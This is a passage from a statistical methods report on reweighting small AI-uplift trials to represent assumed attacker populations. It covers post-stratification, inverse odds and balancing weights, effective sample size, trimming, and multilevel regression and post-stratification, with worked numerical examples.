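The simplest method needs only the trial's results by stratum and the attackers' share of each stratum. Every volunteer in a stratum gets the same weight:

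weight = attackers' share of the stratum ÷ volunteers' share of the stratum

| Stratum | Volunteers' share | Share in trained mix | Weight | Share in novice mix | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.5% | 10% | 0.8 | 60% | 4.8 |
| B | 75% | 30% | 0.4 | 30% | 0.4 |
| C | 12.5% | 60% | 4.8 | 10% | 0.8 |

Under the trained mix, the weighted successes in the AI arm add up to 3 × 0.8 + 33 × 0.4 + 8 × 4.8 = 54. The weights in that arm add up to 80, so the weighted success rate is 67.5 percent. In the internet arm, the weighted successes add up to 35.2 out of 80, or 44 percent, so the uplift is 23.5 percentage points. Under the novice mix, the rates are 42.5 percent in the AI arm and 29 percent in the internet arm, so the uplift is 13.5 percentage points.

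The same weights work for both arms because the researchers sorted people into strata before assigning them, which put ten people from C in each arm. Simple random assignment could have put 12 people from C and 58 from B in the AI arm, and 8 from C and 62 from B in the internet arm. With the weights in the table, people with bench experience would then carry 65 percent of the weight in the AI arm and 54 percent in the internet arm. If the success rates in each stratum stayed the same, the uplift would be 0.258. Dividing by each arm's own shares instead of the whole sample's removes this error.

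Post-stratification gives everyone in a stratum the same weight, so in stratum C a volunteer with a week of lab experience counts as much as one with five years. Degtiar and Rose warn that using too few strata leaves residual bias. Finer strata would separate these volunteers, but some strata would soon be empty.

### Inverse odds weighting

Inverse odds weighting replaces the strata with a model, so it can handle many traits at once. It takes the volunteers' traits and results, plus an assumed distribution of traits among attackers:

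1. Draw a list of simulated attackers from the assumed distribution, each with a full set of traits.
2. Stack them with the volunteers in one dataset.
3. Fit a membership model, usually logistic regression, to get each volunteer's participation score, *p* (the chance that someone on the combined list with those traits is a volunteer).
4. Give each volunteer the weight (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, the odds of being an attacker and not a volunteer.
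5. In each arm, divide the summed weights of those who succeeded by the summed weights of everyone, then subtract one arm's rate from the other's.

Researchers have built a target population from an estimated distribution before. Nguyen and colleagues used a dataset that other researchers had created to represent people diagnosed with HIV in the United States in 2006, based on a government estimate of how their demographic traits combined. Wang and colleagues report that, in the original analysis, the treatment cut the hazard of AIDS or death to 0.51 times the control group's in the trial, and to 0.57 times after reweighting. But health authorities based their estimate on data from real patients, and nobody has such data on attackers.

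For the constructed trial, 160 simulated attackers in the trained mix would include 96 from stratum C, which has 20 volunteers. If the model gives each stratum its own score, the odds are 96 ÷ 20 = 4.8 in C, 16 ÷ 20 = 0.8 in A, and 48 ÷ 120 = 0.4 in B, the same as the post-stratification weights.

The choice of 160 simulated attackers was arbitrary. With 16,000, the weights would be 80, 40 and 480, each a hundred times as large. That factor cancels in step 5, so the uplift would still be 0.235. Simulating more attackers adds no information about uplift, because none of them did the task.

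Standard errors must not shrink as the list of attackers grows, but careless use of software can make them shrink. The weights of the 160 volunteers now add up to 16,000. A program that treats them as head counts would report a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, as if 8,000 people had worked in each arm. The bootstrap is safer. The analyst draws new samples from the volunteers at random, with replacement, repeats the whole calculation for each sample, and measures how much the uplift varies. The only benefit of a longer list is that it removes the random noise of the draw.

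Step 5 divides by the summed weights because dividing by a fixed number, as some versions of the method do, can produce impossible rates. If the AI arm had 12 people from C and everyone in the arm succeeded, dividing by 80 would give a success rate of 111 percent.

### When the membership model is wrong

The model can give each of three strata its own score, but with continuous traits the analyst has to assume how the odds depend on them, typically that the log odds change linearly with each trait. We can show the effect of this assumption by coding strata A, B and C as experience levels 0, 1 and 2 and fitting a logistic regression with one slope. The volunteers' average level is 1.0 and the trained mix's is 1.5.

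| Method | Weighted shares of A, B and C | Average level | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-stratification | 10, 30 and 60% | 1.50 | 0.235 |
| Inverse odds, 160 simulated attackers | 2, 59 and 39% | 1.36 | 0.207 |
| Inverse odds, unlimited simulated attackers | 5, 68 and 28% | 1.23 | 0.189 |

The true weights fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and then rise to 4.8, which no single slope can reproduce. The weighted sample therefore has too many people from B, and its average experience is too low. The estimate also depends on the length of the list, which should have no effect. A longer list multiplies all the odds by the same factor if the model's form is right, but it also changes the slope if the form is wrong. An easy test is to run the calculation with two very different numbers of attackers. If the uplift changes by more than the sampling noise, the membership model has the wrong form.

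### Balancing methods

An analyst can also skip the membership model and solve directly for weights that make the volunteers match the attackers on chosen averages. Josey, Berkowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Transporting Experimental Results with Entropy Balancing*, describe one way to do this. Many sets of weights would produce the right averages, and entropy balancing picks the one that minimizes

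sum of (*w* × log *w* − *w*)

subject to the weighted averages of the traits equaling the target's. This keeps the weights as even as the averages allow and always positive. The input can be as little as a list of averages, such as a mean experience level of 1.5 and a 40 percent share with AI skills, so the method suits an attacker population that nobody can describe in more detail.

In the constructed trial, matching only the average level of 1.5 gives weighted shares of 1, 48 and 51 percent and an uplift of 0.226. These shares differ from the trained mix, but the uplift is close to the trained mix's 0.235. Every mix with an average level of 1.5 has an uplift between 0.225 and 0.25, so in this trial the average nearly determines the uplift. It would determine it exactly if uplift rose linearly with experience. If the analyst also specifies the share in stratum C, the weights are again 0.8,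 0.4 and 4.8.

Josey and colleagues recommend a version they call calibration, which matches each arm to the target separately. An older version matches the two arms to the target as one combined group. In their simulations of a 200-person trial, the average squared error was 0.18 for calibration and 1.18 for the older version, even though both matched the same averages. When the arms are small, chance differences between them cause a lot of error, and calibration removes those differences for the chosen traits.

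One-step weighting makes the trade-off between bias and noise explicit. Chattopadhyay, Cohn and Zubizarreta (2022), in *One-step weighting to generalize and transport treatment effect estimates*, start from two facts about a weighted average. Its bias depends on how far the weighted traits are from the target's, and its variance is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. So in each arm they minimize

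sum of *w*²

with weights that add up to 1 and bring each average within a chosen tolerance of the target's. A looser tolerance allows more bias and gives less noise.

This method needs a rule against negative weights. If the analyst matches only the average level in the constructed trial, the weights that minimize the sum are proportional to −1, 1 and 3 for strata A, B and C. A success in stratum A would then lower its arm's success rate. These weights give an uplift of 0.2125, the same as fitting a straight line in each arm and taking the difference between the lines at level 1.5. If the analyst forbids negative weights, stratum A gets a weight of zero and the uplift is 0.225.

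Balancing fails if no set of positive weights can match all the target's averages at once. In simulations by Josey and colleagues with 200 trial participants and a target sample of 1,000, calibration found a solution in only 48 percent of runs when the two populations overlapped poorly. It found one in 66 percent when they added four traits that had no effect on the outcome, two of which differed between the populations. Such a failure reveals a problem that could go unnoticed with inverse odds weighting, which would have returned an estimate from the same data. The remedy is to match fewer traits or loosen the tolerance.

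Josey and colleagues also warn that when the target's averages are estimated from a sample, treating them as exact produces too many false positives. An assumed mix of attackers has no sampling error, so its averages can be treated as exact, but the resulting interval applies only if attackers have that mix.

### Outcome models and the doubly robust combination

Outcome modeling predicts success rates for the attackers instead of weighting the volunteers. In each arm, the analyst fits a model that predicts success from the traits, uses it to predict a success rate for every attacker profile, and averages those rates, weighting each by the profile's share of the attackers. A model with a separate rate for each stratum again gives an uplift of 0.235. A straight line in each arm gives 0.2125 for the trained mix, as above, because the line predicts that 46.25 percent would succeed without AI,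 while the stratum rates imply 44 percent.

A doubly robust estimator starts from these predictions and uses the weights to correct them. If *g*(*x*) is the arm's predicted success rate for profile *x*, *Y* is a volunteer's actual result and *w* is the volunteer's weight, then in each arm:

success rate = attackers' average of *g*(*x*) + [sum of *w* × (*Y* − *g*(*x*))] ÷ [sum of *w*]

The second term is the model's average prediction error among volunteers weighted to resemble attackers. The uplift is the AI arm's rate minus the internet arm's.

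This example uses the straight line and the correct weights of 0.8, 0.4 and 4.8. In the internet arm, the line's predicted success rates are 3.75 points too high in A and C and 1.25 points too low in B, so the weighted average of actual minus predicted success is −2.25 points. Adding this to the line's estimate of 46.25 percent gives 44 percent. In the AI arm, the stratum rates happen to lie exactly on a line, so the correction is zero, and the uplift is 0.235.

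If instead the outcome model has the right rate for each stratum but the weights are wrong, the model's errors average zero in every stratum, so even the faulty weights from the one-slope regression leave the estimate at 0.235. The estimator therefore works if either the outcome model or the weights are right. When both are wrong, with the weights from 160 simulated attackers, it gives 0.221. In this case that is closer than either method alone, but Degtiar and Rose note that the combination can also do worse. If both models omit an effect modifier, both are wrong, and the estimator doesn't correct that error.

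### What simulations found

In a simulation, researchers know the true effect, so they can measure each method's error. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* reports 100,000 runs for each of several trial sizes. In one set of runs, about 200, 500 or 1,000 people from a cohort of 2,000 entered the trial, and entry depended strongly on a trait that changed the effect. The outcome was a continuous score with random noise of standard deviation 1. The next table gives each method's typical error (the square root of its average squared error), calculated from the published biases and variances.

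| Method | Trial of 200 | Trial of 500 | Trial of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Inverse odds, divided by a fixed number | 2.11 | 1.09 | 0.68 |
| Inverse odds, divided by the summed weights | 1.06 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Outcome model | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Doubly robust | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

In the simulated trial of 200 people, weighting with a correct model gave a larger typical error than not weighting. It cut the bias from 0.77 to 0.06 but added enough noise to outweigh that gain. Weighting was clearly better only at 1,000 participants. This is a concern for anyone planning to reweight an uplift trial, since most have fewer than 200 people. But entry into the simulated trial depended strongly on three traits, and weighting would add less noise if the trial participants and the target population differed less.

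The outcome model did best partly because it was correctly specified in the simulation. *Generalizing causal inferences from individuals in randomized trials to all trial-eligible individuals* (2017) and *Efficient and robust methods for causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019), which pools several trials, report the same ranking, but their favorable results for outcome models also come from correctly specified ones.

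Josey and colleagues also tested wrong models, with 1,000 runs for each case. In their trials of 200 people with a target sample of 1,000, an outcome model of the wrong shape missed a true effect of 8.9 by 1.45 on average. A standard doubly robust estimator reduced that bias to 0.22, but its estimates varied much more between runs, so its average squared error was 2.87, the same as the outcome model's. Calibration had an average squared error of 0.76. When the researchers withheld an effect modifier, every method was biased, by between 0.18 and 0.30.

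Chattopadhyay and colleagues report even larger gains from balancing. In simulated randomized studies of roughly 500 people, one-step weights had typical errors 86 percent smaller, on average, than weights from a participation model. In some runs, the participation model put nearly all the weight on one person. The best results came when the method balanced exactly the traits that determined the outcome and the outcome depended on those traits linearly. An analyst of uplift could not expect to know that these conditions hold.

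A larger study, which Ling, Montez-Rath and colleagues (2022) summarize in *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications to Generalize or Transport*, found no satisfactory method when the trial was only 2 percent of the size of the target population. Relative size can't be a rule for simulated attackers, because the analyst chooses how many to simulate. The number of volunteers who resemble the attackers should matter instead.

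### Choosing a method

| What the analyst has | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A few strata with several volunteers in each arm | Post-stratification | Ignores differences within strata and fails if one is empty |
| Many or continuous traits, and an assumed distribution for all of them | Inverse odds weighting | Noisy in small trials and sensitive to the membership model |
| Only averages for the attackers | Entropy balancing, calibration or one-step weighting | May have no solution, and matches only the chosen averages |
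| Traits that predict success well, and attackers within the volunteers' range | Outcome model | A wrong shape causes bias that the margin of error doesn't show |
| Many traits and doubts about both models | Doubly robust estimator | Can be very noisy when weights vary a lot |

For a trial of about 160 people, post-stratification on two to four strata seems the best main analysis. Anyone can check it by hand, and the other methods give the same answer when their models fit each stratum separately. If some strata are nearly empty, a multilevel model is better.

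An analyst shouldn't choose outcome models on the basis of simulation results when success is rare. Only nine people completed the core sequence in the Active Site trial, far too few to model success from several traits. Each task also needs its own outcome model, whereas one set of weights works for every task in a trial. Weights don't depend on the results, so the analyst can fix them before seeing any.

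Running a second method is a useful check. Using data from a trial of heart surgery, *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* compares six estimators of the effect among patients who had declined to take part. The estimated change in ten-year risk of death ranged from −1.3 to −1.9 percentage points, compared with −3.0 in the trial itself. Such agreement suggests that the choice of model made little difference, but it isn't evidence that the assumptions shared by all six were true.

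### Checking the balance

After calculating weights, the analyst should confirm that the weighted volunteers resemble the attackers. The usual measure, for each trait, is the standardized difference:

(weighted average among volunteers − attackers' average) ÷ attackers' standard deviation

In the trained mix, experience level has a standard deviation of 0.67. Its standardized difference is −0.75 before weighting and −0.20 after weighting with the one-slope regression and 160 simulated attackers. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat an absolute difference below 0.05 as good balance, and these weights don't meet that threshold. Ling and colleagues say there is no general agreement on a threshold. Meeting a cutoff matters less for a trait that barely changes uplift than for bench experience.

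The check has to cover each arm separately. In the earlier example with 12 people from C in one arm and 8 in the other, the weighted share with bench experience would be exactly 60 percent across both arms combined, which matches the target. Within the arms, the shares are 65 and 54 percent, with standardized differences of 0.10 and −0.12. These errors cancel in the combined check, but they add up in the uplift because it is the difference between the arms.

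The weighted sample can also match the target population's averages but have the wrong mix of people. Entropy balancing on experience level brings the standardized difference to zero but gives stratum A 1 percent of the weight instead of 10. The analyst should also compare the shares of each level and of important combinations, such as people with both bench experience and AI skill. If a combination's share is far off, adding the combination to the list of averages to match will fix it, provided both arms contain such people.

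## Extreme weights and effective sample size in a small trial

Under the trained mix, 20 of the constructed trial's 160 volunteers carry 60 percent of the weight, because few people with bench experience signed up and the analyst believes most attackers have some. The estimate of 0.235 therefore depends mostly on those 20 people. Effective sample size is the usual measure of the resulting loss of precision.

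### Kish's formula

Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Worth Weighting?*, scale weights so that someone with a weight of 1 stands for one person, someone with a weight of 2 counts as two people, and someone with a weight of 0.5 counts as half a person. If *w* is a person's weight, and all results in an arm are independent and have the same variance, σ², the variance of the arm's weighted success rate is:

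σ² × (sum of *w*²) ÷ (sum of *w*)²

An ordinary average over *m* people has a variance of σ² ÷ *m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the formula that the survey statistician Leslie Kish published in 1965:

effective sample size = (sum of *w*)² ÷ (sum of *w*²)

In the constructed trial, the weights are 0.8 for the 20 people in A, 0.4 for the 120 in B and 4.8 for the 20 in C. Across all 160 people, the weights add up to 160 and their squares add up to 12.8 + 19.2 + 460.8 = 492.8. The effective sample size is 160² ÷ 492.8, or about 52.

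The standard error shows the same loss. The variance of the uplift is 0.037 in A, 0.0081 in B and 0.041 in C. Multiplying each by the square of the stratum's share in the trained mix, and adding, gives:

0.10² × 0.037 + 0.30² × 0.0081 + 0.60² × 0.041 = 0.0159

The reweighted estimate has a standard error of 0.126, compared with 0.076 for the unweighted trial. Its 95 percent interval runs from −0.01 to 0.48, which now includes zero uplift. Stratum C accounts for 93 percent of the variance. A trial with the same make-up would need about 440 people to reduce the standard error to 0.076.

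Losses of this size are common in medicine. Ling and colleagues tabulate ten trials of treatments for drug abuse that other researchers had reweighted to resemble patients across the United States. The standard error rose in eight of them, more than tripling in two, and fell in the remaining two. Three of the ten trials had statistically significant results before reweighting, and all three lost significance afterwards.

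### When the effective sample size misleads

Kish's formula uses only the weights and assumes that results vary equally in every stratum. According to the 2023 paper on the software package *balance*, it also assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome. In the constructed trial they are related, because people in C have the highest weights and the highest success rates.

Kish's formula still works well here. It gives an effective sample size of 52, and a trial that recruited people in the trained mix's own proportions would need about 54 to match the standard error of 0.126. But if people in C succeeded 90 percent of the time without AI and 95 percent with it, their results would vary little, and the weighted sample would be equivalent to about 88 people. If half of C succeeded in each arm and only 2 percent of A and B did, it would be equivalent to about 35. The formula would still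 give 52 in both cases.

Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, criticize the formula on these grounds in computer simulation, where analysts also use weighted samples. They point out that the same weights can work well for estimating one quantity and disastrously for another. This also applies to trials with several tasks, such as the Active Site trial. One set of weights would give the same effective sample size for cell culture, at which more than half the participants succeeded, and for the core sequence, which about 6 percent completed.

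A high effective sample size also doesn't show that the weights are right. The unweighted trial has the highest possible value, 160, but describes the wrong mix of people. The one-slope regression that missed the true weights for the trained mix gives about 96, well above 52, but its estimate is 0.207 instead of 0.235.

### How much depends on one person

A weighted estimate is often easier to judge by how far one result could move it. With the trained mix, changing one result among the AI users in C moves the estimate by 0.06, as the first calculation showed, while the same change in B would move it by only 0.005.

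A leave-one-out check removes each participant in turn and recalculates the estimate. Here the estimate ranges from 0.20, when an internet user in C who failed is removed, to 0.29, when an AI user in C who failed is removed. Removing anyone from A or B changes the estimate by less than 0.01.

The trial could easily have been more fragile. If it had enrolled 20 people in A, 136 in B and only four in C, two in each arm, each person in C would have a weight of 24, and the effective sample size would be about 11. One changed result in C would move the estimate by 0.30, which is more than the whole estimate of 0.235. If both AI users in C succeeded and one of the two internet users did, the estimate would be 0.355. Leaving out the internet user who succeeded would raise it to 0.655, and leaving out the one who failed would lower it to 0.055.

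### Nine successes in a real trial

Rare successes cause the same problem even when a trial has many participants. Any reweighting of the Active Site trial's main outcome depends on the nine people who completed the core sequence, four with AI and five without. Hong and colleagues report a difference in success rates of −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9.

Suppose one of the four successful AI users resembled the attackers of concern and had a weight of 4.8. Suppose also that the other eight successful people across both arms had weights of 1, and that the weights in each arm averaged 1. The success rate with AI would rise from 5.2 to 10.1 percent, and the uplift would change from −1.4 to 3.6 percentage points. If the person with the weight of 4.8 had instead been in the internet arm, the uplift would be −6.4 points. Nobody could tell from such data whether AI helped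 people of that kind or whether one capable person was assigned to one arm by chance.

An effective sample size for the whole AI arm would not show this. Applying Kish's formula to the successes alone is more useful, though this measure is proposed here and not established. Weights of 1, 1, 1 and 4.8 give 7.8² ÷ 26.04, so the four successes are equivalent to about 2.3 equally weighted ones. Reweighting seems pointless for this outcome. Cell culture is a much better candidate because it had 95 successes across the two arms.

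### What the remedies change

Analysts can shrink extreme weights in several ways, but each one changes the mix of people that the estimate describes, as these results for the trained mix show.

| Method | Weighted shares of A, B and C | Effective sample size | Uplift | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 10, 30 and 60% | 52 | 0.235 | 0.126 |
| Cap weights at 2.4 | 14, 43 and 43% | 85 | 0.207 | 0.099 |
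| Match average experience to within 0.1 | 0, 60 and 40% | 91 | 0.210 | 0.097 |
| Exclude stratum C | 25, 75 and 0% | 128 | 0.138 | 0.083 |
| Merge B and C | 10, 77 and 13% | 159 | 0.164 | 0.077 |
| No weights | 12.5, 75 and 12.5% | 160 | 0.163 | 0.076 |

Survey researchers routinely use *trimming*, which means capping the largest weights or excluding the people who have them. *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys* (2023) set a maximum weight of 10 and acknowledged that this would bias the estimates. In the constructed trial, a cap of 2.4 halves the weight of everyone in C. The interval becomes 0.01 to 0.40, which excludes zero, but the estimate now describes attackers of whom only 43 percent have bench experience. An analyst who reports it as the result for the trained mix is claiming a significant effect for one population using an estimate for another.

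The cap can still be worth using. If the stratum uplifts in the trial were exactly right, it would add 2.8 points of bias but reduce the typical total error from 12.6 points to 10.3. With the same standard errors, capping would do worse than the full weights only if the uplift in C exceeded that in A and B by more than about 45 points. But nobody knows the true difference, and a trial with ten people per arm in C can't measure it well.

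The direction of the bias matters for safety decisions. *Design Sensitivity and Its Implications for Weighted Observational Studies* (2023) points out that when people with large weights also have large effects, trimming tends to exclude those who benefit most. The trained mix has this pattern, so trimming makes AI look less helpful to attackers. Under the novice mix, where A has the large weights and the smallest uplift, capping weights at 2.4 raises the estimate from 0.135 to 0.150.

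Merging strata can undo almost all of the weighting. With B and C combined, the effective sample size is high, at 159, but people with bench experience get only 13 percent of the weight, and the estimate is nearly the same as the trial's unweighted result. Merging makes sense only for strata with similar uplifts or similar weights.

The table's third row is an example of penalized balancing, using one-step weighting that lets average experience fall 0.1 short of the target's 1.5. Adding volunteers won't remove the resulting bias if the tolerance stays the same. Burman, Gamalo and colleagues found this kind of lasting bias in another method that smooths its weights (*Transporting Randomized Trial Effects to Real-World Populations via Riesz-Calibrated Optimal Transport*, 2026). They remove it by also requiring the weighted trial to match a growing set of the target's averages, but a small trial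 may not have enough people for that.

Using fewer covariates is the remedy with the fewest drawbacks when the omitted trait doesn't change the uplift. In the earlier example, where the attackers included more men than the volunteers did, adjusting for sex multiplied the variance by 1.64. If sex were unrelated to bench experience, adjusting for it as well as bench experience would cut the effective sample size from 52 to about 32. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) proposes a compromise in which the analyst relaxes the target for some traits and keeps it fixed for the rest. For example, an analyst could hold bench experience at the attackers' level and let the age distribution move towards the volunteers'.

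For an uplift trial, it seems best to show estimates with the full weights and with one cap side by side, and to state the mix that each describes. The analyst should choose both the weights and the cap before seeing any results. Miratrix and colleagues suggest that researchers who only want to know whether an effect exists can often do without weights. In their survey experiments, weighting made little difference to the estimates but reduced statistical power. However, their samples were broadly representative of the public, while volunteers for an uplift trial are not representative of attackers. An unweighted result can show that AI helps some people, but not how much it would help the trained mix.

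### When ordinary intervals fail

The intervals so far are the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. They assume that the estimate roughly follows a bell curve and that the data give a fair idea of its spread. Both assumptions can fail when a trial has few people or few successes.

If, in the version of the trial with four people in C, both AI users succeed and both internet users fail, the estimated uplift in C is 1.00. Its estimated variance is zero because the two people in each group have the same outcome. With the other strata's success rates unchanged, the uplift for the trained mix is 0.655, with an interval from 0.59 to 0.72. That interval includes no uncertainty from C, even though C is the stratum with the least information. If the true success rates in C were 50 and 80 percent, its estimated variance would be zero in about a third of such trials.

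The bootstrap has the same weakness, because it only reuses results that occurred. If it resamples within strata, a stratum with two identical results gives the same estimate every time. If it resamples whole arms, about a quarter of the samples contain nobody from C in at least one arm, and the calculation fails. Discarding those samples without reporting it would understate the uncertainty.

Rare successes also make the bootstrap unreliable in larger strata. If 6 percent of people succeed, a stratum of ten has a 54 percent chance of containing no successes. The bootstrap would then treat that stratum's success rate as zero, although the data are compatible with a rate as high as 26 percent. If one success carries a large weight, the bootstrap estimates form separate clumps, because that person is missing from about 37 percent of the samples and appears at least twice in about 26 percent.

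Hong and colleagues faced this problem in an unweighted analysis. So few people succeeded that they replaced their planned test, which was based on the bell curve, with Fisher's exact test, which works with small counts. For success rates they used Wilson intervals, which stay between 0 and 100 percent and don't shrink to zero width when everyone fails.

Researchers can adapt these methods to weighted data:

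- **Wilson intervals with the effective sample size.** Survey statisticians often put the weighted success rate and the effective sample size into a formula made for small counts. Newcombe's method, which Hong and colleagues used for differences, then combines the two arms. In the four-person example this gives 0.07 to 0.86, instead of 0.59 to 0.72. For the original trial it gives −0.03 to 0.46, close to the ordinary interval. The method is only approximate, and it inherits the faults of Kish's formula.
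- **A randomization test.** The analyst shuffles the AI and internet labels within each stratum many times and counts how often the weighted difference is at least as large as the real one. This works with any weights, but it tests only whether AI changed anybody's result. Four people can be split into two pairs in six ways, so even the most extreme result in C would arise by chance one time in six.
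- **A Bayesian calculation.** The analyst starts with a range of plausible success rates for each stratum and updates it with the data. This avoids zero variances, but the starting range matters a great deal in small groups. If every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible at the start, the estimate in the four-person example falls from 0.655 to about 0.35.

None of these methods helps when a stratum has nobody in one arm. *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys* filled each empty cell with one made-up observation while calculating weights. That lets the program run, but in an uplift trial it would add no information about how someone in the empty cell would perform.

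### What to report about the weights

A single effective sample size for the whole trial can hide a low one in one arm. *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* (2025) gives an example with groups of 128 and 68 people. Weighting the smaller group to resemble the larger leaves a total effective sample size of 149 out of 196, which looks adequate, but the smaller group's effective sample size is only 21.

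The total can also be wrong because the two arms' weights may be on different scales, as *Sensitivity of weighted least squares estimators to omitted variables* (2025) notes. If everyone in one arm of 80 has a weight of 1 and everyone in the other arm of 80 has a weight of 0.5, the formula gives an effective sample size of 144 for the trial instead of 160. Calculating the effective sample size separately for each arm avoids this.

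The same applies to strata. *Target Trial Emulation with the R Package TTE* (2026) warns that an acceptable overall figure can conceal nearly empty groups late in a study, when few patients remain under observation. In an uplift trial, the nearly empty group is more likely to be an attacker profile. These are the figures an analyst could report for the two versions of the constructed trial:

| | 20 people in C | 4 people in C |
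|---|---|---|
| Largest weight | 4.8 | 24 |
| That person's share of their arm's weight | 6% | 30% |
| Effective sample size per arm | 26 of 80 | 5.5 of 80 |
| Effective sample size of C, per arm | 10 | 2 |
| Largest change from one altered result | 0.06 | 0.30 |

The report should also give the leave-one-out range and the number of successes in each arm and stratum. Analysts who use regression need these checks too, because regression gives participants unequal influence even though it doesn't display any weights. In an example from *On the implied weights of linear regression for causal inference* (2021), an ordinary regression left the treated group with an effective sample size of almost 98 percent of its actual size, and the control group with 48 percent.

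## Multilevel regression and post-stratification when strata are nearly empty

Trimming makes the trained-mix estimate steadier by giving the 20 people in stratum C less weight. Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) keeps the attackers' shares the same and adjusts the stratum uplifts before averaging them. It estimates each stratum's uplift partly from that stratum's results and partly from the other strata's, so the estimate for a stratum with few volunteers depends mostly on the others.

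### A method from opinion polling

MRP comes from political polling, where a national sample may include only a handful of people from a small state. *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression* (Gelman and Little, 1997) proposed the method. Its regression estimates all the groups together, so an analyst can divide the population into many more groups than plain post-stratification allows. *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification* (Park, Gelman and Bafumi, 2004) used it to estimate opinion in each American state from national polls of 1988 and 1992, and compared the estimates with election results. Other researchers later forecast an election from a poll of Xbox users, who were very unlike the electorate.

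Unlike pollsters, an analyst of uplift has no large sample, no official statistics on how many people belong to each group, and no eventual election result to check estimates against.

In *Know your population and know your model*, Kennedy and Gelman (2019) extend MRP to randomized experiments by letting the treatment effect vary with people's traits and then averaging over the population. They simulate a trial of a course to reduce maths anxiety, in which the 300 students differ from the wider university in their mix of genders and degree subjects. In the sample, anxiety fell by 2.89 points more with the course than without it. The MRP estimate of this difference for the whole university was 4.77 points. The true value was 4.20, so MRP reduced the error from 1.31 points to 0.57, though this is one simulated dataset with known population counts.

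Gao, Kennedy and Simpson (2021), in *Treatment effect estimation with Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, simulated a large trial in American schools. MRP estimated effects in groups as small as 1.3 percent of the population with less bias and variance than standard methods. Their sample was representative of the target population, so the result supports using MRP for small groups but doesn't show how well it works when volunteers differ from the target.

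### The model for an uplift trial

For a trial with one success-or-failure task, the model gives each stratum *j* two numbers:

log-odds of success without AI = *a*ⱼ

log-odds of success with AI = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ

The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds of success, so *b*ⱼ is the effect of AI in that stratum. The model treats the strata's values as draws from two bell curves:

*a*ⱼ ~ normal(*a*, *s*ₐ)

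*b*ⱼ ~ normal(*b*, *s*_b)

Here *a* and *b* are averages across strata, and *s*ₐ and *s*_b are the spreads around them. If *s*_b is zero, AI has the same odds ratio in every stratum. If it is very large, the model estimates each stratum's AI effect almost separately. For values in between, the model pulls each stratum's effect partway towards the average, which is called *partial pooling*.

As with any other outcome model, the analyst then converts the log-odds to success rates and averages them within each arm, weighting each stratum by its share of the attacker population. If the model includes more traits, each gets its own set of *a* and *b* values. In a review of survey weighting, Gelman warns that estimates adjusted by ordinary regression can become highly variable when there are many interactions. The bell curves limit this variability by keeping poorly measured effects close to the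 average.

### Partial pooling by hand

A simpler version of the model works directly with the stratum uplifts and treats their errors as normal. The pooled uplift for a stratum is:

common mean + *k* × (stratum's own uplift − common mean)

*k* = spread² ÷ (spread² + standard error²)

The spread is the standard deviation of the true uplifts across strata. The common mean is a weighted average of the three uplifts, with weights proportional to 1 ÷ (spread² + standard error²).

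Suppose the spread is 0.05. The squared standard errors are 0.037 in A, 0.0081 in B and 0.041 in C, which gives a common mean of 0.165. For stratum C, *k* is 0.0025 ÷ 0.0435, or 0.057. C's uplift therefore keeps less than 6 percent of its distance from the mean, falling from 0.30 to 0.165 + 0.057 × 0.135, or 0.17. With a spread of 0.20, *k* is 0.49 and C's uplift becomes 0.24.

| Assumed spread | Uplift in C | Trained mix | Standard error | Novice mix |
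|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all strata equal) | 0.16 | 0.163 | 0.076 | 0.163 |
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.168 | 0.081 | 0.163 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.180 | 0.092 | 0.160 |
| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.202 | 0.108 | 0.152 |
| Unlimited (no pooling) | 0.30 | 0.235 | 0.126 | 0.135 |

The last row shows direct weighting. Pooling makes the estimates for the two attacker mixes more precise and brings them closer together, because it shrinks the differences between strata that cause the two estimates to differ.

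MRP uses the attackers' shares exactly, but pooling changes how much each stratum's results count. The trained mix is 10 percent A, 30 percent B and 60 percent C. With a spread of 0.05, the estimate for that mix weights the observed uplifts in A, B and C at 16, 66 and 18 percent. With a spread of 0.20, the weights are 17, 43 and 40 percent. Pooling therefore moves influence back to B, the well-filled stratum, much as trimming does. Unlike with trimming, the analyst justifies this by claiming that B's results are informative about people like those in C, and the estimate is wrong if that claim is wrong.

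### Choosing the spread

The spread can in principle be estimated from the data, but three strata provide very little information about it. The observed uplifts of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.30 differ by less than chance alone would usually produce, so the best-fitting spread is zero. But these results are only about twice as probable with a spread of 0.05 as with a spread of 0.20. An analyst whose software reports only the best-fitting value would conclude, on almost no evidence, that all attackers gain the same 0.163.

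The assumed spread therefore largely determines the answer. In Bayesian software, the analyst makes this assumption by choosing a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values, before seeing the results. A common choice is a half-normal distribution, the upper half of a bell curve centered on zero. With a scale of 0.10, it gives the spread an even chance of exceeding 0.07 and about a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding 0.20.

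About 95 percent of strata should have uplifts within two spreads of the common mean, so a spread of 0.05 puts nearly all of them within 10 percentage points of it. That seems too narrow for strata that range from no science study to bench experience. A spread of 0.20 allows differences of 40 points in either direction, which seems more than enough.

Earlier trials can narrow the range a little. The uncertain Active Site estimate for biology experience implies that uplift in cell culture changes by about 9 points per standard deviation of experience, and uplift could easily vary more in a more diverse group than those volunteers. A half-normal prior with a scale between 0.10 and 0.20 looks reasonable for the constructed trial. The two ends of that range give trained-mix estimates of about 0.17 and 0.18. Even a scale of 0.50 gives only about 0.19, because small spreads fit the data slightly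 better.

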